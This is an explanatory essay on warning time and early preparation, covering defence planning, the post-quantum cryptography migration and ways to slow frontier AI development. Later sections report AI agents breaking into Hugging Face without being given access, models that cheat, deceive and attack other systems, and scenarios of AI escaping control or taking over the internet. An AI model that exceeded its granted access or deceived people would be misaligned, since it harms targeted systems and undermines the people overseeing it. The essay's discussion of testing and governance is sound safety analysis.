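Britain took six and a half of its assumed ten years' warning to notice that conditions had changed and agree on a response. A careful government would therefore decide in advance which events should end the assumption and who has the authority to end it. It would also check regularly how long its factories and training schools would take to expand.

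An opinion article, *Stand easy we can't afford a war until 2020*, proposes a new British ten-year rule. The ten years would again restart every day, but intelligence services would continuously test the assumption, and the defence ministry would speed up its purchasing so that the period could fall to seven or even five years. This is much safer than Churchill's version, provided that the people testing the assumption are free to reach a conclusion that requires more spending. Henderson's success in 1931 shows that a review can leave a bad assumption in place.

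If Australia revises its strategy every two years, planners may also not address a danger that appears just after one revision until the next, two years later. Hellyer puts the first of Australia's planned nuclear-powered submarines at least six years away. If a protection took six years to deliver, it could arrive eight years after the danger appeared.

Maintaining the capacity to build ships costs money every year, but it does not require buying a full fleet. If a ship takes four years to build and a navy orders one each year, four are always under construction, and the yard keeps its workers and suppliers. Australia's government adopted this approach when it committed to continuous naval shipbuilding. Some of the ships may be out of date before they are needed, but the yard will still be able to build better ones.

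## Must encryption be replaced before quantum computers arrive?

Britain and Australia had to guess how long they could wait before preparing for war. Cryptographers have a short formula for deciding how long they can wait to replace encryption, but they still have to guess one of its three numbers.

Encryption scrambles information so that only the intended recipient can read it. A customer and a bank that meet online have no shared secret to scramble with, so their computers use *public-key cryptography*. In the simplest version, the bank publishes one key and keeps a related key private. Anyone can lock a message with the public key, but only the private key can open it. The bank can also use its private key to make a *digital signature*, which anyone can check with the public key. Encryption protects card payments, messaging apps, hospital records and transfers between banks, according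 to The Korea Times' *Why the race is on to protect encryption from AI* (2026).

### How a quantum computer would break it

In RSA, one of the two common kinds of public-key cryptography, the public key contains a large number that is the product of two secret primes. Anyone who finds the primes can work out the private key. In RSA-2048 the number has 617 digits, and no known method lets an ordinary computer find the primes in a practical amount of time.

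In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor found a method that a quantum computer could use to find a number's prime factors. *Building Shor's Algorithm in Lean* (2026) explains that the method relies on "order finding", which means measuring how often a pattern repeats. To factor 15, for example, one can start with 7. Dividing 7, 7², 7³ and 7⁴ by 15 leaves remainders of 7, 4, 13 and 1, and higher powers repeat these four remainders in the same order. Because the pattern has length four, 7⁴ − 1 is a multiple of 15. It also equals (7² − 1) × (7² + 1), or 48 × 50. The largest number that divides both 48 and 15 is 3, and the largest that divides both 50 and 15 is 5, which gives the prime factors of 15.

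For a 617-digit number, the pattern is far too long for an ordinary computer to find where it repeats. A quantum computer uses *qubits*, which can be in a combination of 0 and 1. Shor's method makes the wrong repeat lengths cancel out, so that the right one is likely to remain. A variant of the method breaks elliptic-curve cryptography, the other common kind.

### Mosca's inequality

Mosca (2015), in *Cybersecurity in an era with quantum computers*, argued that organisations must replace this cryptography before large quantum computers exist, and sooner still if they must keep secrets for a long time. His rule uses three numbers: *x*, the years that data must stay secret; *y*, the years that migration to new encryption takes; and *z*, the years until someone has a quantum computer that can break the old encryption.

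A migration that starts today ends in year *y*. Just before it ends, somebody sends the last message under the old encryption, and that message must stay secret until year *y* + *x*. If the machine exists before then, its owner can read the message too early. So some secrets will leak if

*x* + *y* > *z*

Suppose messages must stay secret for 10 years (*x*), migrating to new encryption takes 8 years (*y*), and a quantum computer that can break the old encryption arrives in 15 years (*z*). The last message sent under the old encryption, in year 8, must stay secret until year 18, but the machine could decrypt it from year 15. The same is true of everything sent under the old encryption after year 5, so three years of traffic are at risk. To protect all of it, the organisation would have had to start migrating three years ago.

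The rule depends on attackers being able to record encrypted traffic today and read it once they have the machine, a tactic known as "harvest now, decrypt later". If the machine arrives in year 15, secrets that must last ten years are at risk from year 5. An organisation that waits for the machine to appear gets its warning ten years after the threat arrived. Ari Schwartz of the law firm Venable told American congressional staff in November 2026 that governments often pay for security after an incident. "If we do that in this case, we lose," he said, according to MeriTalk's *Experts Urge Federal Agencies to Move Faster on Quantum Defenses*.

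It is unclear how much would leak, partly because intelligence services do not publish what they store. A message would leak only if an attacker had recorded it, kept it for years and still wanted to read it. Most messages lose their value long before ten years have passed.

Nobody knows *z*, so a planner needs a spread of dates. These odds are invented, with *x* and *y* still at 10 and 8.

| Machine exists in | Chance | Traffic at risk if migration starts now | Traffic at risk if it starts in three years |
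|---|---|---|---|
| Year 10 | 20% | 8 years | 11 years |
| Year 15 | 30% | 3 years | 6 years |
| Year 20 | 30% | None | 1 year |
| Year 30 | 20% | None | None |
| Weighted average | – | 2.5 years | 4.3 years |

Starting the migration now leaves a 50% chance that some secrets leak, and waiting three years raises it to 80%. A planner who put only the average date, year 18.5, into the inequality would miss this risk and conclude that there was just enough time, since 10 + 8 is less than 18.5. For data that must stay secret for only one year, a migration that starts now is safe on all four dates.

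### Signatures and old equipment

The calculation is different for digital signatures, because someone who forges a bank's signature in 2040 cannot use it to redirect a payment the bank settled in 2027. For most signatures *x* is therefore zero, and the migration only has to finish before the machine exists, which in the example leaves seven years to spare.

The exception is equipment that is hard to update. Many devices check the signature on each software update with a key that the manufacturer built into the hardware. The US National Security Agency (NSA) warns that such parts may be difficult or impossible to change after purchase, according to MeriTalk's *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum Acceleration for National Security Systems*. An electricity meter installed in year 7 and kept for fifteen years would still accept the old kind of signature in year 22, long after an attacker could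 forge one. Here the equipment's service life takes the place of *x*. Scrapping the meter costs money, but it is at least possible, unlike recalling a recorded message.

### How long migration takes

The Global Risk Institute's *Quantum Computing* points out that broken cryptography cannot be fixed quickly, because a replacement takes years to develop. By contrast, a company that finds malicious software on its network can remove it.

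In 2016, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) asked cryptographers for methods that a quantum computer could not break. It chose four in 2022 and published the first three standards in August 2024. One of them, ML-KEM, lets two computers agree on a secret key, and the other two, ML-DSA and SLH-DSA, produce digital signatures. Replacing the old methods everywhere takes longer than designing the new ones. In October 2026, NIST released a plan to discourage the old methods after 2030 and prohibit them under its standards after 2035, according to Help Net Security's *NIST starts the countdown to retire quantum-vulnerable encryption* (2026). If everyone keeps to that plan, the replacement will be complete nineteen years after NIST first asked for new methods.

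Earlier migrations were no quicker. SHA-1 turns a file into a short fingerprint, which is then digitally signed. In 2005 Chinese researchers showed that finding two files with the same fingerprint took much less work than it should. The main web browsers stopped accepting SHA-1 certificates in the first half of 2017. That February, a team from Google and a Dutch research institute produced two different documents with the same SHA-1 fingerprint. The web's migration took nearly all of the roughly twelve years between the warning and this demonstration. NIST does not expect to retire SHA-1 completely until the end of 2030. Qryptonic (2025), a security company, cites a NIST figure of 23 years for the change from the standard cipher Triple DES to its successor, AES.

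Some of the replacement work has gone faster. Cloudflare, which carries a large share of the world's web traffic, told The Korea Times that 73% of the human traffic on its network already uses encryption designed to resist quantum computers. A few companies make most browsers and run much of the network, so they can change both ends of a connection with software updates. But a hospital or power company has to find every device that uses the old methods, then wait for its suppliers. Benjamin Vigouroux of Orange Business says most organisations do not fully know where they use cryptography.

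The American government wants its most sensitive civilian systems to use the new key agreement by the end of 2030 and the new signatures by the end of 2031. If an agency meets the first deadline exactly and a capable quantum computer appears in 2031, the computer's owner could read messages the agency sent as early as 2021 that had to stay secret for ten years. No finished standard existed to protect those messages until 2024, so for them the threat may already have arrived. The physicist Shohini Ghose makes the same point in IBM's *Q-Day has already begun. Are you ready?*, saying that the day quantum computers break encryption is "in a sense, in the past".

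### The machine is getting smaller

Physical qubits make frequent errors, so a quantum computer must combine many of them to form one reliable *logical* qubit. *Resource Estimation via Efficient Compilation of Key Quantum Primitives* (2026) gives a deliberately simplified example in which breaking RSA-2048 takes 4,096 logical qubits, each made from 729 physical ones, or about three million physical qubits in total.

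More careful designs have changed that total a great deal. Gidney and Ekerå's *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers in 8 hours* (2019) put it at 20 million. That estimate assumed superconducting qubits on a flat grid, each linked only to its neighbours, with an error in about one in a thousand operations. Gidney's *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers with less than a million noisy qubits* (2025) lowered the figure to below a million.

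Several designs from 2026 lower the qubit count by assuming different hardware. *Shor's algorithm is possible with as few as 10,000 reconfigurable atomic qubits* (2026) uses single atoms that the machine can move, though its central estimates for breaking RSA-2048 are well above 10,000. *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits* (2026) relies on a kind of superconducting circuit that suppresses one of the two main types of error.

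| Published | Hardware assumed | Physical qubits to break RSA-2048 |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Superconducting grid | 20 million |
| 2025 | Superconducting grid | Under 1 million |
| By March 2026 | Superconducting, with ten links per qubit ("Pinnacle") | Under 100,000 |
| March 2026 | Movable atoms | About 67,000 to 102,000 |
| October 2026 | Cat qubits | 22,593, or about 45,000 in a less favourable case |

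Only the first two rows are directly comparable. *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (2026) notes that the Pinnacle machine would need nearly a month to break one key, and that its dense wiring might be harder to build than a much larger, simpler machine. It describes using half a million qubits on an ordinary grid as the more feasible way to break elliptic-curve keys of the usual size. The fall in estimated qubits from 20 million to about 20,000 therefore overstates how much closer the threat is.

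Even the twentyfold drop between the first two rows matters to anyone watching for a warning, because it means the requirement halved about every seventeen months. As an invented example, suppose today's machines are a thousand times too small and double in size every two years. Someone who watched only the machines would expect to wait twenty years. If the requirement also kept halving every seventeen months, the wait would be a little over eight. The requirement cannot keep falling forever, but the early progress towards breaking encryption happens in published mathematics, and someone who only counts qubits would miss it.

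Experts disagree about when a quantum computer will be able to break today's encryption. In April 2015 Mosca gave a 1 in 7 chance that one would break some important public-key cryptography by 2026 and a 1 in 2 chance by 2031, according to Utimaco's *What is the Mosca-theorem?*. No such machine is known to exist, and if none does, his numbers now imply about a 42% chance of one by 2031. In a 2024 Global Risk Institute survey, 32 experts put the chance of one within ten years at between roughly a fifth and a third on average, depending on how one reads their answers. The survey predates most of the designs in the table. The Korea Times reports that some experts now see a significant chance of such a machine between 2029 and 2031.

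### Would anyone announce it?

The University of Waterloo's *What is quantum-safe security?* warns that the decisive advances may not become public until it is too late. A company that built the first quantum computer able to break current encryption would have good commercial reasons to announce it, but an intelligence agency would have stronger reasons to keep it secret, because its targets would change their encryption as soon as they knew. Britain read German Enigma messages for most of the Second World War and did not reveal this until the 1970s.

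In a joint statement in December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their researchers, while testing unreleased AI models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, without using a quantum computer. The companies had told the American government, but did not publish their methods or the exact dates of the discoveries. On 2 December the NSA told operators of national security systems to "immediately accelerate" their migration. According to The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography* (2026), three American agencies, including the NSA, said in a joint statement that there was no immediate and widespread threat, and did not name the affected systems.

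Outsiders had to guess which encryption was at risk. A rumour that an AI company had broken RSA-2048 spread for days beforehand, but Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic paper leaves RSA encryption intact as global cybersecurity panic intensifies* (2026) found nothing to support it. Several cryptographers suspected an elliptic curve called P-256, according to CNA's *Google, Mozilla move to ditch widely used cryptographic standard after NSA warning*. Google then announced that its Chrome browser would stop trusting certificate authorities' P-256 keys on 15 March 2027, which gave website owners just over three months. The consultant Nadim Kobeissi saw no sign that Google knew of a practical way to break the curve.

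With these discoveries, *z* becomes the time until anyone can break the old encryption by any method, since a mathematical shortcut on ordinary computers could come before the quantum machine. The discoveries also made the early work more valuable than its planners had expected. OpenAI and Anthropic say that the new weaknesses do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, so a replacement designed to resist quantum computers was already available when a different threat appeared. Outside experts cannot fully check this claim while the methods stay secret.

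### The case against haste

The mathematician Gil Kalai has argued for years that noise will prevent large quantum computers from ever working. Other critics point to how little existing machines have done. Physicists used Shor's algorithm to factor 15 in 2001, and later records mostly used numbers that were especially easy to factor. In 2025 the computer scientists Peter Gutmann and Stephan Neuhaus mocked these records by reproducing them with a 1981 home computer, an abacus and a dog that barked three times.

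The size of the numbers factored so far is a poor measure of progress, though the joke describes the records accurately. As with aircraft and the Atlantic record, there is a threshold to cross first, because a quantum computer has to correct its own errors before it can factor anything large. Google reported in 2024 that a logical qubit on its Willow chip became more reliable as the chip used more physical qubits to form it. That is evidence against Kalai's view, though storing one logical qubit is much less than computing with over a thousand. A sceptic also has to do more than rule out a machine in 2031, because if *x* + *y* is eighteen years, an organisation starting now is safe only if the machine comes after 2044.

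Cost is a more ordinary objection. Jean-François Bobier of Boston Consulting Group estimates that the transition will cost 2.5% to 5% of one year's IT budget, spread over several years. For an organisation that spends $100 million a year on IT, that is $2.5 million to $5 million in total. Owners of old equipment will pay more, because some of it cannot run the new cryptography. They would have replaced much of it within ten years anyway, and the extra cost is small if they require the replacements to support the new cryptography.

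The best argument for going slowly is that the replacement might be less secure. SIKE, a candidate in NIST's competition, attracted interest because its keys were unusually small. In early July 2022 NIST kept it for further study. Within weeks Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru broke its weakest version in about an hour on a single core of an ordinary processor. Cryptographers had been studying the idea behind SIKE for eleven years. Anyone who had hurried to replace RSA, which only a future machine could break, with SIKE alone would have ended up with encryption that a laptop could break.

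In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed another attack, which its Claude Mythos Preview model had helped to find, on HAWK, a candidate for signatures. Information Age's *Did Anthropic's AI really just break data encryption?* reports that NIST then dropped HAWK. On 30 November Anthropic published a theoretical quantum attack on the kind of mathematics behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA, two of the finished standards. It is faster than earlier attacks only on keys much larger than anyone uses, and NPR's *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026) explains that it would need a quantum computer with more atoms than the observable universe. Anthropic nevertheless said the result lowered its long-term confidence in both standards.

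SIKE and HAWK failed as candidates, and a long public competition is partly meant to find such failures. These failures are better evidence for NIST's decision to spend eight years on the competition than for leaving the old encryption in place.

### Using old and new together

An organisation can protect itself against a flawed replacement by keeping the old method as well. In a *hybrid*, two computers agree on one secret with the old method and another with the new, then mix them into a single key. An attacker has to break both methods, so the new one still protects the connection if a quantum computer breaks the old one. If someone finds a flaw in the new method, the connection is still as secure as it was with the old method alone.

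Google and Cloudflare tested SIKE in 2019 by pairing it with an elliptic-curve method. When Castryck and Decru broke SIKE three years later, the elliptic-curve half still protected any recordings of those test connections. A quantum computer could one day decrypt those recordings, but the same was true of all other web traffic at the time.

After Anthropic's November result, a review group of 21 independent cryptographers advised organisations to continue the migration, because a quantum computer could break the existing systems far more easily than the new ones. According to The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Found A Theoretical Weakness In Quantum-Resistant Encryption*, the group also recommended hybrids that combine different kinds of mathematics and asked NIST to standardise more alternatives. NIST has already standardised one for signatures, SLH-DSA, which does not use the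 mathematics that Anthropic attacked but produces much larger signatures.

Hybrids answer the SIKE objection well for key agreement, where they add about a kilobyte of data in each direction. They are less convenient for signatures, because an ML-DSA signature takes up at least 2,420 bytes, compared with 64 for a P-256 signature, and a single web connection may need several. Using two methods also requires more code, which gives programmers more chances to make mistakes.

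Chrome began using Kyber, an early version of ML-KEM, before NIST had finished the standard. The final version was incompatible with Kyber, so Google had to switch in late 2024 (The Hacker News, *Google Chrome Switches to ML-KEM for Post-Quantum Cryptography Defense*, 2024). The switch was easy because Chrome updates itself, and the connections made in the meantime had some protection against later decryption. A satellite with Kyber built into its fixed hardware could not have switched. The review group therefore also wants systems in which engineers can replace one method quickly, because nobody yet knows which of the new methods will last. Such systems would also reduce *y* the next time a method fails.

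## Can a warning period be created or lengthened?

Cryptographers can prepare for a quantum computer but cannot choose when somebody builds one. The companies that create the danger from AI also test for it, decide who may use their models and set much of the pace of development. They could give everyone else more time by looking for dangerous abilities while these are still weak, delaying the spread of new abilities, or developing them more slowly.

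### Testing for a level below the danger

Large AI developers publish safety frameworks with *capability thresholds*, levels of ability at which the company promises to take some precaution. A threshold gives warning only if it is lower than the dangerous level. In its first Responsible Scaling Policy (2023), Anthropic aimed to set the warning level at one-sixth of the dangerous level, measured in "effective compute" (the computing power used in training, adjusted for better methods). It said it would test its models each time their effective compute had grown fourfold.

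The gap between the warning level and the danger level has to be larger than the growth between tests. A model may be just under the warning level at one test and cross it the next day. By the following test, its effective compute has grown fourfold, and another 1.5-fold increase would bring it to the danger level. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, the company gets about nine months' warning when it tests the model exactly at the warning level, but only about two months when the earlier test falls just short of that level. If it tested only after every sixfold increase, it might get no warning.

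OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework sets two capability levels. In hacking, a model is "High" if, for example, it can automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. It is "Critical" if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. OpenAI promised to have safeguards in place before it releases a High model and while it is developing a Critical one.

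In *Coordinated Pausing*, Alaga and Schuett propose that a developer whose model fails a test for dangerous abilities should pause some of its work and warn its competitors, who would pause related work until adequate precautions were in place. No company has to follow such a scheme, and Anthropic gave up part of its own promise to pause in February 2026. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause for lack of safeguards unless it had a significant lead over its competitors.

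OpenAI's models show how long the interval between two thresholds for hacking ability can be. On 5 February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as High, according to the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026). It declared GPT-6 Astra Critical on 1 September, 208 days later. The interval may have been closer to six months, because OpenAI had said on 7 August that it could not rule out the Critical level.

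The warning may have been even shorter than six months. OpenAI treated the February model as High only as a precaution, so the first model to actually reach that level may have come later. OpenAI's agents also attacked Hugging Face in July, when the highest level OpenAI had declared for hacking was still High. The February announcement therefore gave five months' warning of the first serious incident.

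Tests become less useful as models improve, because a test can rule out a dangerous ability only while the model fails it. Suppose the longest tasks in a test take a person 16 hours, and a model becomes dangerous once it can do 40-hour tasks. A model that fails the 16-hour tasks is still below the dangerous level. If it passes them all, its limit could be 17 hours or 170, so the company cannot rule the danger out. METR's time-horizon measurements reached this point in May 2026. Researchers can write longer tasks, but that takes months, while models keep improving.

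### Using the time before a capability spreads

The first AI model with a dangerous ability usually belongs to one company. Other people can prepare during the diffusion gap, the time until that ability is widely available. Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, calls this gap an "adaptation buffer" in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*. She is writing about criminals and terrorists who might use AI to attack power grids or make pathogens.

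She thinks governments cannot keep such an ability from them forever, because each level of performance becomes cheaper to reproduce. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-3. Training it cost at least $4.6 million in computing power in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that. By 2024, 29 organisations had trained models using more computing power than GPT-3 took.

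Toner imagines that a small nuclear weapon needed less uranium every year. Inspectors could begin by watching enrichment plants, but eventually they would have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. Controls would become both more intrusive and less effective. Even real nuclear controls, which benefit from a physical bottleneck, have required decades of diplomacy and sometimes military confrontation, according to an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University.

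Toner still supports temporary delay. The buffer begins when people can clearly foresee an ability and ends when it is widely available, so forecasting earlier or slowing the spread lengthens it. In February 2025 OpenAI wrote that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices to create known biological threats. Toner took this as a clear forecast and concluded that the buffer for that danger had already begun. In July 2025 OpenAI treated its new ChatGPT agent as High capability in biology, again as a precaution, so the forecast had added about five months to the buffer.

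The time the diffusion gap adds depends on what counts as widely available. *Open-weight* models, which anyone can download, are about four months behind the best closed models in overall ability. The UK AI Security Institute found a lag of four to seven months in hacking skills. But a large open-weight model may still need a rack of expensive chips. Toner says an ability that first requires a world-class computing cluster can often run on a laptop with a good gaming chip a couple of years later. A well-funded criminal group may therefore get a new ability within months, and an amateur much later.

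If biology followed the same lag as hacking, the buffer Toner identified lasted nine to twelve months. That was enough time for governments to stockpile masks but not to develop a universal flu vaccine, both of which are on her list of possible measures.

To find measures that still work after an ability has spread, Bernardi and colleagues divide the path to harm into steps and ask what society could do at each. Their examples for a terrorist attack on critical infrastructure include the following.

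| Aim | Possible measures |
|---|---|
| Avoid the harmful use | International agreements to prosecute attackers, better detection of intrusions |
| Defend against the attack | AI tools for defenders, networks for sharing information about threats |
| Remedy the damage | Spare capacity in essential services, plans for rapid repair, compensation |

Bernardi and colleagues offer the list to help people think of options and do not claim that each one would work. The options also take very different amounts of time. Companies can share a warning within days and write a repair plan within months. A utility may wait years for a spare high-voltage transformer, so four to seven months is only enough time to order one.

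### The restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The company withheld it from general sale and gave access to about fifty organisations, including large technology companies and groups that maintain widely used free software. The aim of this effort, called Project Glasswing, was for them to find and repair flaws in their own code before attackers had a comparable model.

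Mozilla fixed 271 flaws that the model had found in a single new version of its Firefox browser. Repairs elsewhere were slower. When Anthropic announced the model, it said maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the possible flaws the model had found. People had to check each report, write a repair and make sure it didn't break anything else.

Users then have to install the repair, and publishing it can help attackers, who compare the old and new code to find the flaw. Mozilla can update most copies of Firefox automatically within days, but hospitals with old equipment need much longer, just as they need longer to change their encryption.

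Restricting a model also costs its developer money, and other companies can catch up. According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, Amodei wrote in October that Anthropic had held Mythos back from February to June and had probably given up much of its several-month lead. Fortune (2026) reports that American officials judged OpenAI's GPT-5.6 to have abilities similar to those that led to restrictions on two later Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had suspended both models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and offer restricted versions.

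A company can also lose control of its model. Bernardi and colleagues point out that Meta's Llama appeared online a week after Meta offered it to researchers on request. Toner adds that someone might invent a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking, which would leave no gap. She does not expect her approach to be enough if several new threats arrive within a few years.

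### Does slow adoption already give society decades?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think society will have far more time than these figures suggest. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish between inventing an AI method, building useful products with it, and changing how people and organisations work, which is slow. Factories took nearly forty years to gain much from electricity, because owners had to redesign buildings and production lines around electric motors. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to take decades to transform the economy too, especially in fields such as medicine, where mistakes are dangerous and regulators require evidence.

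If they are right, people will have time to respond to many of AI's effects on jobs, schools and courts. Their argument also gives a reason to prefer general resilience to drastic controls on AI development, since people can correct problems as AI comes into use.

This argument is much weaker for deliberate attacks. A criminal does not need a regulator's approval or have to retrain ten thousand employees. Slow adoption can even help him, because the hospital he attacks may take years to install better defences. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that most protection against misuse should be outside the AI model. Email filters, for example, can stop a fraudulent message whether a person or a machine wrote it. This is sensible advice, but the filters have to be in place before the messages arrive.

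A diffusion gap gives no protection from harm that the first system does by itself. If an AI system escapes its developer's control in the laboratory, it does not matter that competitors are four months behind or that most firms have not yet adopted AI. Toner likewise writes that her argument does not cover the danger of losing control of AI models, and she is less hopeful that adaptation would work there.

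Narayanan and Kapoor reply by distinguishing a system's abilities from its power. They expect organisations to withhold important powers until a system has proved reliable in less important work, which would rule out many disasters in which people hand over control too readily. But OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during the July 2026 test without being given access. It is fair to call this an ordinary security failure that better isolation would have prevented. It still shows that an AI system can gain access that nobody decided to give it, and that this can happen before release.

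### Building the brakes before they are needed

Developers would have to delay a dangerous ability itself to gain time against a threat that may begin in the laboratory. In late July 2026, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies, including chief executives and chief scientists, signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier", according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for controlling the pace of automated AI research.

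Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that the letter asked for mechanisms to slow AI down to be prepared, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. That is early preparation, since governments that later decided to slow AI down would already have ways to check computing centres and training runs.

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes why companies might not slow down on their own. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side would be better off if all held back, but each gains by going ahead whatever the others do. A company that slows down alone loses customers and researchers, and a competitor may create the same danger almost as soon. An agreement could solve this only if the companies could check whether the others were complying and violations had consequences.

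### "An extra year or two"

In September, Amodei (2026) proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that each company first let outside evaluators work inside it with roughly the access of an employee. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and their governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step.

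Amodei argues that a slowdown would have been of little use in 2023, because models were then too weak to show the behaviour that researchers needed to study. Today's models do cheat, deceive and attack other systems, so researchers can now work on these problems directly. He thinks that even "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels could greatly reduce the risk if researchers used it well.

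The slowdown would have to be large. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months, agents that behaved as badly as those of July but were more capable could take over the internet. If a danger is *T* years away at the current pace, delaying it by *G* years means cutting the pace to *T*/(*T* + *G*) of its current rate. With twelve months left, the companies would have to halve their pace to gain one year and cut it to a third to gain two. With six months left, they would have to cut it to a third to gain one year and to a fifth to gain two.

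Governments objected at once to Amodei's proposal. President Trump answered that "whoever wins AI wins", and China called it a "Cold War playbook", according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. The Chinese newspaper Global Times saw it as an attempt to keep China behind. That reading had some basis, since Amodei also wanted tighter limits on the sale of advanced chips to China, as The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports. He wanted to prevent China from overtaking the United States during a slowdown. The United States and China did agree that month on a hotline for reporting AI incidents, a small part of what a joint slowdown would need.

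Competition law is another obstacle because it generally forbids rivals from agreeing to limit what they produce. Amodei accepts that some forms of coordination would need government support.

### How much time the November proposals would gain

On 30 November, Amodei (2026) became more specific in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, asking for a law with five elements, including mandatory testing and a "speed limit" on AI systems that build their own successors. The speed limit would make a company wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to improve the next one. Amodei still rejected a full pause as "both infeasible and undesirable". Anthropic adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment and moved the start of its next large training run from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks.

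A waiting period before a company uses a new model delays progress by less than its own length, because researchers keep working with the previous model. If the new model would double the speed of research, sixty days with the old model produce as much as thirty days with the new one, so a sixty-day wait delays progress by thirty days. These delays add up because the company has to wait again after every new model.

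*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) estimated the effects with a model of AI progress built by the AI Futures Project.

| Measure | Median delay |
|---|---|
| Wait of 60 to 90 days after every improvement, from January 2027 | About 2 months until AI fully automates AI research, and 3.5 to 5 months until it can do nearly all white-collar work |
| Wait of 14 days throughout the same period | About 2 weeks and 4 weeks |
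| One six-week delay to a large training run | 2 to 3 days until dangerous abilities arrive |

Lifland calls these estimates highly uncertain and thinks the last one is slightly too low. The six-week delay gains so little because the rest of the company's research continues. Even the longest waiting period falls well short of the extra year Amodei hoped for. However, his proposed law would also let an agency block models whose safeguards were inadequate for their abilities.

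Some critics want to go much further. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China, and would probably need an international agreement. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate that agreement. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) compares AI development to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon at 90 kilometres an hour. He thinks the 14-day wait is like slowing to 85 when the driver should stop.

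Tech Trenches, a personal blog, doubts that outsiders can verify such delays. Nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date, and Anthropic decides for itself when its security work is good enough. The blog still accepts that some delay took place, because the company had already mentioned one in its IPO prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk. Embedded evaluators are supposed to solve the verification problem, but Mowshowitz says in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the companies have not given them full employee-like access, partly to protect trade secrets.

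OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future* on the same day as Amodei's second essay. The proposal calls for limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities, which would rise as safety methods improve. Companies would have to show adequate safeguards before crossing each threshold. OpenAI would measure the thresholds partly by *perplexity*, which reflects how well a model predicts the next word of a text. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*, the proposal does not name the first limit, say who would check it or set a penalty. OpenAI's chief scientist has also admitted that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and misses some kinds of improvement.

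A delay also has to lead to safety work that would not otherwise have happened. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that OpenAI moved resources to safety during its August pause. Anthropic says it moved more than 100 employees from its main capabilities teams to safety and security and fixed over 18,000 weaknesses in its own systems (La Nación, *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*). This is useful work for a few weeks, but the number of weaknesses fixed is a poor measure of whether a company can control its next model.

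Slowing only the leading companies could shorten the diffusion gap. If the makers of open models kept their present pace, a new ability would appear in a leading laboratory later but reach the public on the same date, so defenders would have less time with it before attackers got it. But many developers of open models learn from the leading ones, so they would probably slow down somewhat too.

Laws also take time to pass. Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act seventeen months after the Exxon Valdez spill. If it took as long over Amodei's proposal, the law would pass in April 2028, but the danger he described in September 2026 could arrive between March and September 2027.

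## When is it better to start early, and when to wait?

A year gained by slowing AI down helps only if people have something useful to do with it. Some work is more valuable the sooner it begins, while other work is better left until the threat is close enough to understand clearly. In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), the philosopher Toby Ord gives one reason to delay work and four to start early.

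### One reason to delay and four to hurry

The reason to delay is *nearsightedness*. The further off a threat is, the less people know about its form, its likelihood and the best way to deal with it. Ord imagines someone who spends ten years trying to make self-improving AI safer. She may then find that another danger was greater, that regulation mattered more than research, or that ordinary AI researchers would have done the work anyway. Starting early wasn't foolish, but it made her depend more on luck than she had to. The same would have been true of anyone who hurried to adopt SIKE.

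*Course setting* means checking whether effort is going in the right direction and redirecting it if not. Ord's example is a movement that trains specialists in one danger when it needs people who could work on several. If such a movement trains 50 people a year and finds the mistake after two years instead of ten, 400 fewer people get the wrong training.

*Self-improvement* is a lasting gain in what a person or organisation can do, provided it needs little upkeep. Students take a degree at the start of a career because they then have decades to use it. An organisation gains in the same way from better management, or from fixing a weakness that might have destroyed it.

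*Growth* is work that produces more resources later. Money invested at a few per cent a year doubles in two or three decades. Recruitment can be faster, because some recruits will recruit others. Ord thinks an hour spent on it early could well produce a hundred hours of later work. Recruitment slows once the people most likely to join have joined, and growing too fast can change a movement's values or make it collapse.

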